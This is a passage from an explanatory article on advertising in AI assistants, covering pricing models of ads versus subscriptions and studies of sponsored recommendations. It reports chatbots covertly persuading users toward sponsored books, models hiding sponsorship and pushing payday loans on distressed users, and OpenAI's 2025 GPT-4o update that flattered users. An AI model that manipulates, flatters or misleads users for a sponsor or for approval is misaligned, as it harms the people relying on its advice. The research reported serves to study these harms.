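| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.016 | +0.004 |
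| 0.6 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.048 | +0.010 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.500 | 0.245 | 0.313 | 0.141 | −0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.598 | −0.038 |

The user at 0.4 gets a useful service for the first time. The user at 0.6 gets a worse service than before but saves more than enough money to make up for it. The user at 0.75 saves too little to make up for the worse service. The user at 0.9 gets the same ad-free service as before but pays 0.5975 instead of 0.56, because the plan for people at 0.75 is now a worse alternative. In this example, about 42% of users gain, the top third lose and the bottom quarter get nothing either way.

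The pattern requires λ + r to be less than δ. If ads earn more than that, even the keenest users see them and there is no ad-free plan. It also requires λ to be no more than 1 − δ. If λ is larger, only some of the people who see full ads are better off.

Under these conditions, the price of ad-free service rises by exactly r/4, which is half of what the provider earns from showing full ads to someone who gets no useful service. As a rough guide to scale, if such a user brought in $2 a year, ad-free service would cost $1 a year more. OpenAI's advertising projection for 2030 works out to about $42 a year per user, which would imply an increase of about $21 a year, or less than $2 a month.

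The losses also depend on the provider changing its old offers. The user at 0.75 would happily keep the previous plan at 0.313 if it still existed. By contrast, Plus still cost $20 a month in the United States after ChatGPT began to carry ads. If the service is also unchanged, a subscriber who moves from Plus to Go presumably prefers Go. The model's prediction could still be right if Plus would have become cheaper without the ads, but we can't tell that from the price alone.

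### Is society better off?

In the illustration, users' total gain falls by about 17%, from 0.0417 to 0.0345, while the provider's profit rises by about 73%. Ji and colleagues prove that the sum of the two always rises under the model's main assumptions. If r were 0.02 instead of 0.15, users' total gain would also rise slightly, because the keenest users would lose much less. Ads are therefore better for users when most of the revenue depends on giving them a good service.

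The sum of profit and users' gains includes ad revenue from the bottom quarter of users, who see full ads and get nothing useful. That revenue accounts for nearly a third of the provider's extra profit in the illustration. The model assumes these users stay because they are indifferent, but in practice many would leave a useless chatbot.

The measure also values benefits by what people would pay. Someone with a low valuation may have little use for an assistant or little money. If lack of money is the main reason, the small gain at 0.4 understates how much access matters to that person, and the case for ads is stronger than it appears from the totals.

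The main model doesn't explain a useful free plan, because everyone who gets useful service and values it also pays something. Its low-priced plans with full ads are more like ChatGPT Go than ChatGPT's Free plan. A useful free plan appears when Ji and colleagues divide users into three groups and assume that the lowest group would pay nothing for quality. The provider improves that group's service only because better service makes the ads more valuable.

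In this version, if ad returns to quality were high enough, all three groups would be on the same free plan, with full ads and maximum quality, so nobody would pay for an upgrade. This requires a unit of quality to bring in more ad revenue than even the keenest user would pay for it.

### When a limit on ads helps

If a regulator limits ad intensity, each answer loses less quality to ads, but the provider earns less from improving its answers. In another example, Ji and colleagues set δ to 0.9, λ to 0.5 and r to 0.18, so ads at full intensity are very harmful, but good service also adds a lot to ad revenue.

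| Limit on ad intensity | Quality supplied to user at 0.5 | Quality experienced by user at 0.5 | Total gain of all users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete ban | 0 | 0 | 0.0417 |
| 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.116 | 0.0490 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0316 |

The moderate limit more than doubles the quality the user at 0.5 experiences, even though the provider supplies less. It also helps keener users, because a better cheap plan forces the provider to offer them a better deal. A much stricter limit can be worse for users than a ban, because it removes most of the money that pays for service to the least keen users, while the remaining ads still reduce quality for those in the middle.

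A slight limit on ads helps users as a group only if full ads destroy more than 62.5% of quality and better service adds enough to ad revenue. In the first illustration, it would hurt them by taking service away from some people who had only just started to get it. A complete ban on ads in that illustration would raise users' total gain back to 0.0417, but everyone between 0.25 and 0.5 would lose their service. The total therefore doesn't show the conflict between people who rely on ads for access and people who pay more because of them.

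Evidence from Facebook suggests that ordinary ads do much less harm than these examples assume. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) analysed a nine-year experiment in which a random group of users saw no ads in their feeds. Among 53,083 people, those with and without ads valued access to Facebook similarly. An earlier version of the study put the median value at $31.95 a month and ruled out a median loss from ads of more than 10% of that. Several of the researchers worked for Meta.

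An ad in a Facebook feed leaves a friend's post unchanged, but a sponsored recommendation in an assistant's answer can make the answer worse. ChatGPT's ads are closer to Facebook's because they appear below the answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that places prewritten ads between parts of an answer without changing its text. That would avoid one source of harm, but people might still trust the answer less. In the paper's survey of 48 people, 65% considered ads in AI answers unacceptable.

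If ads shown separately from the answers reduce the value of the service to users by only a few percent, the argument for limiting their number is weak. Ads that change the advice could do far more harm, but a rule that keeps ads and answers separate would address that more directly than a limit on the number of ads.

### Why cheaper computing can mean fewer ads and more ad revenue

When computing gets cheaper, the provider supplies better service. It also shows many users fewer ads, because each ad now spoils a more valuable service. In the first illustration, halving the cost of quality would raise the share of users on ad-free service from 15% to 22%. Neither the provider nor any user would be worse off.

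Total ad revenue can still rise because the remaining ads are worth more. The user at 0.5 would still see full ads, but the quality supplied would double from 0.2 to 0.4, and ad revenue from that user would rise from 0.115 to 0.155.

This calculation assumes that the value of ads rises in proportion to quality. Ji and colleagues also tried a version in which each further improvement in quality adds less to the value of ads. In that version, halving the cost raised total ad revenue by 3.6%, although no user saw more ads. Revenue does not have to rise in every such case, but the result means that rapid growth in ChatGPT's ad revenue wouldn't by itself show that people are seeing more ads.

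### What earlier theories add

Economists have asked similar questions about television. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 2005) found that a market can produce too much advertising or too little. A broadcaster that cannot charge viewers loses revenue by annoying them only if they stop watching or change channels, so it may show too many ads when viewers have no good alternative. It may show too few if ads bother viewers very little and benefit advertisers a lot.

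Anderson and Coate also found that letting broadcasters charge viewers can make society worse off. A subscription fee shuts out people the broadcaster could have served at no extra cost. This argument is weaker for AI assistants, because each additional user adds to the computing bill.

A price of zero can also affect what a company builds. *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets* (Choi and Jeon, 2022) studies features that help one side of a platform and hurt the other. Suppose a privacy feature is worth $2 a month to each user but reduces monthly ad revenue by $1 per user. A provider that charges $10 a month can add the feature, raise its price to $12 and earn $1 more per user. A provider that would ideally pay its users $3 a month, but can't set a price below zero, will still charge nothing after adding the feature, so it gains only if the feature attracts or keeps enough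 users to cover the lost ad revenue.

Choi and Jeon apply their analysis to technology, privacy and ad load. Their analysis suggests one way that free provision itself, and not just advertising, could distort a provider's objective. A company that could charge a little more for a better service has a reason to improve it that a company stuck at a price of zero lacks.

The model in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) adds people who misread ads. For example, a product might suit half of all users, and an ad might make it look good to 70% of the people the product suits and 30% of the people it doesn't. Sophisticated users know this, so they put the chance that the product suits them at 70% after a good impression and 30% after a bad one. Their average estimate stays at 50%, so ads do not increase their total demand.

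Naive users in this example believe that an unsuitable product never looks good. A good impression makes them certain that the product suits them, while a bad one lowers their estimate to 23%. Good and bad impressions are equally common, so the users' average estimate rises to about 62%. They buy too much, and the seller raises its price for everyone.

The provider profits by offering naive users a free plan with many ads and charging sophisticated users for a plan with few or none. Both groups end up worse off than if the service didn't exist. This happens only when ads mislead naive users enough. Otherwise, the provider earns more from subscriptions.

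Offering separate plans makes the problem worse. If the provider could offer only one plan, heavy advertising would drive sophisticated users away, so the provider would have a reason to limit it. Once those users can pay to avoid ads, the provider no longer has that reason to limit advertising to everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on ad revenue can help consumers.

Their model concerns entertainment services such as social media and streaming, and they say it fits search less well. AI assistants fall in between, since people come with questions but can also choose between plans. If the theory holds for assistants, free users may be less wary of ads than subscribers simply because of who chooses each plan.

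### Rivals, mistakes and steering

Ji and colleagues approximate competition by having the provider weigh users' gains as well as its own profit, without modeling a rival that sets prices or takes away customers. If the provider gives users' gains half as much weight as profit, a third of users would go without service under subscriptions alone, compared with half under monopoly. With equal weight, everyone who values the service would get some. Competition could therefore weaken the argument that people need ads to get access. Anthropic already offers a free plan without ads, which the main model would never predict.

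In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, competition helps less when users misread ads. Naive users overvalue ads, so a rival with fewer ads can't easily win them over. Sellers also compete less on price, because people who have seen different ads want different products.

Users in Ji and colleagues' model know exactly how much ads reduce quality. Real users may not notice the reduction, especially if an ad looks like ordinary advice. The provider reduces ads for keen users only because it would otherwise lose their money. In the first illustration, if users believed full ads reduced quality by less than 20%, the provider would put full ads on every plan, including the most expensive. People might then pay more than the service was worth to them. If they overestimated the harm, they would see fewer ads than the model predicts.

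Deliberate steering could change the results further. In the model, the harm from ads is fixed and the provider delivers exactly the plan it advertised. A real provider could give advertisers more influence over answers after people have signed up.

In this model, the provider has a reason to make ads more harmful on cheap plans. If ads reduce quality by one more unit for the user at 0.4, that user will pay 0.40 less. But the cheap plan also becomes less tempting to keener users, so the provider can charge them 0.60 more in total. It gains 0.20 even if advertisers pay nothing extra for the harm. For users above 0.5 the calculation reverses, so the provider would want the least harmful ads on its better plans. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a platform that can choose how misleading its ads are to naive users chooses the most misleading option.

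A provider that looks further ahead might be more careful. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a platform that decides whether to show an ad with each answer, while users may leave or subscribe later. Its simulations follow 500 users over 20 periods. An ad earns money immediately but might drive away someone who was about to subscribe. That risk restrains the provider only if users notice the harm and blame the service for it.

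### Do paid plans give better answers?

*AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) compared three OpenAI models that represented different levels of access to ChatGPT. A program generated 1,320 short conversations about 11 health topics. Higher readability scores mean easier text, and health authorities recommend roughly 60 to 80 for patients.

| Model | Who could use it | Average length in words | Average readability |
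| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Free users until February 2026 | 227 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Free users | 305 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Paying users | 423 | 42.8 |

The paid model's answers were 39% longer than the newer free model's but hardly easier to read, and their tone was less positive. An automated classifier found more signs of bias in the paid model's answers and the fewest in GPT-5.2-chat's.

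The bias result is weak evidence. The classifier generally gave answers high scores, including an average of 0.65 out of 1 for religious bias in health advice, and Scherr did not check its scores against human judgments. Differences between the models explained only a small part of the variation. GPT-4o is also older than the other models, so comparing it with them does not separate the effect of paying from the effect of a newer generation.

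Scherr did not measure whether the answers were correct. The audit therefore shows that free and paid models can differ in style, but not that subscribers get better health advice. It also used OpenAI's developer interface, where answers may differ from those in the ChatGPT app.

Usage limits are a clearer sign that OpenAI varies quality between plans. Free users who turn off ads get lower limits, which is consistent with ads paying for better free service, but OpenAI could also have lowered the limits just to discourage people from turning ads off.

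The gradual spread of ads allows a better test. Researchers could track the Free plan's message limits, models and tools in many countries, and compare the changes in countries that have ads with those in countries that don't yet. If OpenAI sets the same limits everywhere, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT with assistants that carry no ads, and many other differences between the companies could affect the result.

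## Experiments with sponsored recommendations

The pricing model takes the harm from ads as given. When a seller pays for a recommendation, the harm depends on how much an assistant can change what people buy and whether they notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that measured both in 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books.

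### Choosing a book

Each participant searched a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and picked one to receive after the study. (Delivery problems later led the researchers to pay people the price of the book instead, but everyone chose expecting to get it.) Of the books each person saw, a computer secretly marked a random fifth as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and someone unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

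The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top, without a label.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed sponsored books first but gave every book its original description.
- Persuasion: the same chatbot had hidden instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot had those instructions, but people got a warning beforehand that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside them.
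- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results did not differ significantly between models.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Participants also chose twice whether to swap their book for $1, once before and once after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

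| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to how many people chose a sponsored book, and the 4.4-point gap could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people added another 34 points, which means the instruction moved at least 34 in every 100 people from an ordinary book to a sponsored one.

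Chat placement is the closest of the five to the ads in ChatGPT, because the sponsored product gets a prominent position but the model doesn't argue for it. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, so the 61.2% is an estimate of what a provider could achieve by breaking such a promise.

A provider that earns commissions would have a considerable incentive to make its chatbot persuasive. Shoppers using the persuasive chatbot made 2.3 times as many sponsored choices as the same number of shoppers using the neutral one. Concealing the persuasion reduced sponsored choices by a third, so a provider would probably conceal it only if it feared a reaction from users or regulators.

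Even in the open persuasion group, only 22.3% of people reported any bias. The published figures imply that about 10% of the chat placement group did too, although their chatbot described every book neutrally. The persuasion therefore made only about 13 more people in every 100 suspicious. Among those who noticed it, about 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

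In each group, between 30% and 39% of participants initially kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people who had merely given in to a chatbot should have been quick to take the money.

But roughly two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, though the average title in the catalogue cost more than seven dollars. Many evidently didn't care much which book they got, and people are probably easier to steer when little is at stake. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to electronics or financial products.

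Few people changed their choice after learning about the sponsorship. If 35% of a group kept the book at first, a drop of 5 points means about one in seven gave it up. The others may have liked the book, since a randomly sponsored title can easily be good. The experiment therefore measures how many choices the chatbot redirected, but not how many people ended up with a worse book.

It also can't show whether free users are easier to persuade than subscribers, because nobody paid to use the chatbot.

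### Why the label did little

People who got the warning and the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than people who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. The researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so differences between the two groups of participants could also have affected the comparison. Even a 12-point reduction would leave sponsored books with about 49% of choices, far more than under chat placement.

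Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without realising that the chatbot's advice was a sales pitch, rather than overlooking the labels. The detection score can't show which happened, because the question was about bias. Someone who saw every label but thought open sponsorship was fair could answer that there was no bias and score zero, so the 35.1% is not the share of people who noticed the labels.

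The transcripts suggest why noticing them might not help. The models praised sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes and played down the alternatives. In the unlabelled persuasion group, caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of ordinary books than of sponsored ones. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

Discouraging remarks about the alternatives and flat descriptions of them were the tactics most strongly associated with a sponsored choice. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that those tactics caused the choices. If they did, the "Sponsored" label was in the wrong place. A chatbot could promote a sponsored book by remarking that an unsponsored novel drags in the middle, but the label would appear only on the sponsored book.

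The models also used almost the same tactics in the labelled version, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A more explicit warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a plain notice that a chatbot was an AI with a notice that it had instructions to change the user's opinion. The second notice also described the chatbot's methods, such as citing facts and expert opinions. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. But the experiment was about opinions, and people might respond differently to the same warning when shopping.

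In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Labels warning of this tendency made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed them.

Another approach is to point out the persuasion itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface designed to expose a chatbot's manipulative tactics to the user. A shopping version could flag the remark about the dull novel. A provider that earns money from such remarks has little reason to build one, so probably either an independent developer would have to build it or the law would have to require it.

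### Ads inside the answer

A chatbot can also advertise by mentioning products in its answers. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that did this and told 179 people that they were assessing its personality. Some participants got no ads, some got unlabelled ads, and some got ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

About half of the people in the labelled groups did not notice the link, and only four clicked on it. Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers seem better supported.

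Participants rated the GPT-4o version of the chatbot as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is confirmed, providers that label ads would lose some of their users' trust, while providers that hide them would lose none until users found out.

Participants were more likely to ask the chatbot about the ads than to click on the label. About 18 people asked, and many of them told it to leave the ads out. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Tang and colleagues recommend letting people control advertising through the conversation. For that to work, the chatbot would also have to answer truthfully when someone asks who is paying.

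The chatbot in this experiment advertised in every reply where the product was even remotely relevant. A commercial service would probably show fewer ads, which would annoy people less but could make the ads harder to spot.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people want an ad to appear. For each of 258 conversations, they made four versions of the same answer, with the same ad in a different place in each. People compared the versions in pairs, either all with a "Sponsored" label or all without one. The four scores in each column of the table add up to one, so a score of 0.25 would mean people had no preference for or against that position.

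| Position of the ad | Preference without a label | Preference with a label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

People liked the unlabelled ad best inside the answer, near the end, where it read like part of the advice, but they preferred the labelled ad after the answer, which is where ChatGPT shows its ads. They also thought they would be most likely to click on a labelled ad there, so the position suits advertisers too.

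These two studies suggest that user ratings are a poor safeguard against hidden advertising. People gave higher ratings to answers with ads they hadn't recognised, and they preferred unlabelled ads to be inside the answer. A company that chose the design with the best ratings could end up hiding its ads even if nobody there meant to deceive anyone.

### When a travel site favours an airline

The book experiment shows how people respond to a biased assistant, while *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how readily models become biased when a business asks them to. In the study, 23 models acted as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from users, encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored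 one that cost nearly twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of users who seemed poor.

The size of the commission mattered much less than the user's wealth. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated this part of the work with GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model mostly followed a general request to favour some airlines, unless the user seemed unable to afford them, and evidently did not choose flights to maximise the site's earnings.

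In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. All the models sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 90% of conversations when it used reasoning. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. But when models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

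The results for Claude 4.5 Opus show why these behaviours are worth measuring separately. The model almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it also almost never mentioned the sponsorship. A test that measured only flattering language would have made the model look safe to rely on.

The most worrying test involved payday loans, which are small, expensive and short-term. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote well-known payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. The models had a good reason to refuse under that condition, since a predatory loan is unlikely to benefit someone already short of money. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders at most 1% of the time, but the other nine models tested did so more than 60% of the time.

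An honest operator may not be able to fix the problem with a better prompt. Many models recommended fewer sponsored flights when prompted to act only for the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more, often at rates above 90%. This result is surprising enough to need replication, and newer models may behave differently.

These results matter even if OpenAI keeps its promise about ChatGPT. A travel company can build its own free assistant on a model from OpenAI or another provider and write the system prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that websites should be accountable for what their chatbots recommend, as should the companies that make the models.

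### Asking for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* tested whether users could defend themselves against sponsored recommendations. The researchers repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, then added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table gives the percentage of replies that recommended the sponsored flight.

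| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0 | 0.0 |

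The most successful request asked for a table and told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. With the open-weight models, that instruction was almost as effective on its own. The experiments did not include a request for a table without it, so most of the benefit may have come from telling the model how to choose, although the paper's title attributes it to the table.

This limits the defence. It suits someone who wants the cheapest of several similar flights, but someone choosing a mattress or a therapist can't reduce the decision to a single number as easily, which leaves the model more room to favour a sponsor. The experiment also supplied both flights and their prices in the prompt. An agent that searches for flights itself could leave the cheapest ones out of the table, and the user would have no way to tell.

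The starting rates are less certain than the improvement. The researchers used another AI model to classify each reply, and the open-weight models' original rate was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on which of three classifiers they used. With the table request, the rate was below 2% with all three.

The payday loan results were as bad as in the original study. The two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against such loans. They read 30 replies and concluded that this inflated the count by less than 2%. But 30 replies are too few to establish that, because even if none of them was a warning, as many as 10% of all the replies could have been. In that case, the true rate for the open-weight models would still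 be about 86%.

The researchers argue that comparison can't protect people in financial distress, because they are in no position to shop around. But the researchers did not test any of the four requests on payday loans. A user might get much better advice by asking for every way to cover a bill, ranked by total cost, including help from charities and negotiating with the creditor.

A bigger problem is that people who think to make such a request probably already suspect the assistant. In the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of the unlabelled persuasion group reported bias, even when the researchers asked them directly. If one user in five asked for the table, the open-weight models' average rate would fall only from 46.9% to about 38%. Those who asked might also have compared prices anyway.

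*Just Ask for a Table* recommends teaching the habit in schools and predicts that comparison sites will emerge to check assistants' prices, as they did for airfares. But comparison sites can have the same conflict of interest. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 US Federal Trade Commission complaint against LendEDU, a loan comparison site, as an example of a ranking that depended on undisclosed payments.

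Teaching only some users to protect themselves could make things worse for the rest. A provider has less reason to limit steering if the users most likely to notice it and leave can avoid it with a single sentence. Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar problem in their pricing model, where wary users could pay to avoid ads. A booking site could instead show everyone a neutral table by default, but it would probably earn less commission.

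## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

An assistant can work against its users even when no seller pays for the answer. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reports that when a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

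About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and roughly 95% of them paid nothing. The flattery came from OpenAI's efforts to build a model that people liked. Advertisers can't have caused it, because ChatGPT did not carry ads until February 2026.

### How thumbs-up data changed the model

OpenAI turns a text-producing model into an assistant by training it first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Changing the weight of just one signal can therefore change the model's behaviour.

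The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. The new signal and other changes, including changes to memory, had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

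OpenAI has not published a test that removes the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### The warning that OpenAI overruled

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update before it released it.

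| Check before release | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The finding about daily returns comes from four of the more than 40 current and former employees Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed. Engineers had made many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful and tested those on users. A version known internally as HH did best.

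The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the GPT-4o update was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. The company later said that it had relied on positive signals from users and that this was the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific warning.

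By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. It helped the company choose between finished models, though there is no evidence that return visits were part of the training reward. Choosing models this way can have a similar effect to training on return visits, because a company that makes many versions and releases the one people return to most is selecting for whatever brings them back.

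OpenAI told the reporters that its aim was "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company paid attention to whether users returned because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. Usefulness is often the reason, but someone may also return because the last conversation was flattering, and both visits add equally to a count of daily users.

### A rollback to another flattering model

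Complaints began almost immediately. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, but OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding. ChatGPT therefore kept a flattering default model until August, when it was replaced by GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions.

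OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if user trials looked good. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these cases occurred outside the few days when HH was available. A list of cases also can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people, though many might have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT.

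### When approval and benefit diverge

A company can't directly measure whether an answer improved someone's life, so it uses something it can count, such as a thumbs-up or a return visit. Approval and benefit usually go together, because people like correct and useful answers. But if the model already produces some answers that raise approval without helping, training will reinforce those too.

Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a cafe. A flattering answer praises the idea, while a candid one points out that the rent would exceed the likely sales. The table gives each answer made-up scores between 0 and 1 and combines them using two different weights.

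| Answer | User approval | Benefit to user | Reward with 20% weight on approval | Reward with 60% weight on approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The candid answer gets the higher reward as long as approval counts for less than half of the total. Above that, the flattering answer does.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

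old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. Suppose the original model gives the flattering answer 20% of the time. With β at 20, training cuts that to less than 1% if approval has a 20% weight, but raises it to 45% if approval has a 60% weight. With the 60% weight and β at 50, the figure rises to 83%. The flattering answer's reward is only 0.06 higher at the 60% weight, but strong training turns this small advantage into a large change in behaviour.

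By the same formula, the problem stays small if the original model rarely flatters. If it gave the flattering answer once in a thousand times, training with β at 20 and a 60% weight would raise the rate only to about three in a thousand. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. To apply the penalty, a company must be able to recognise when the user is wrong, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault.

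Return visits can be an even worse measure of benefit to users than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A person whose problem is solved may have no reason to come back, while someone who wants daily reassurance does.

### Do people prefer flattery?

The trials of HH suggested that people did, and so did the experiments in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The researchers first tested 11 models on requests for advice, and the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

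The tested version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title, so the April update was an extreme case of an existing tendency to flatter users.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that affirmed their actions or one that didn't. The table compares the people who had the affirming chatbot with the others.

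| Measure | Difference with the affirming chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot | 8 to 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

Return visits would be a misleading measure of benefit here, because the chatbot that people most wanted to use again also made them less willing to apologise. But the experiment recorded what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they came back. It also compared affirmation with disapproval, so a chatbot that asked questions without taking sides might have been as popular as the flattering one.

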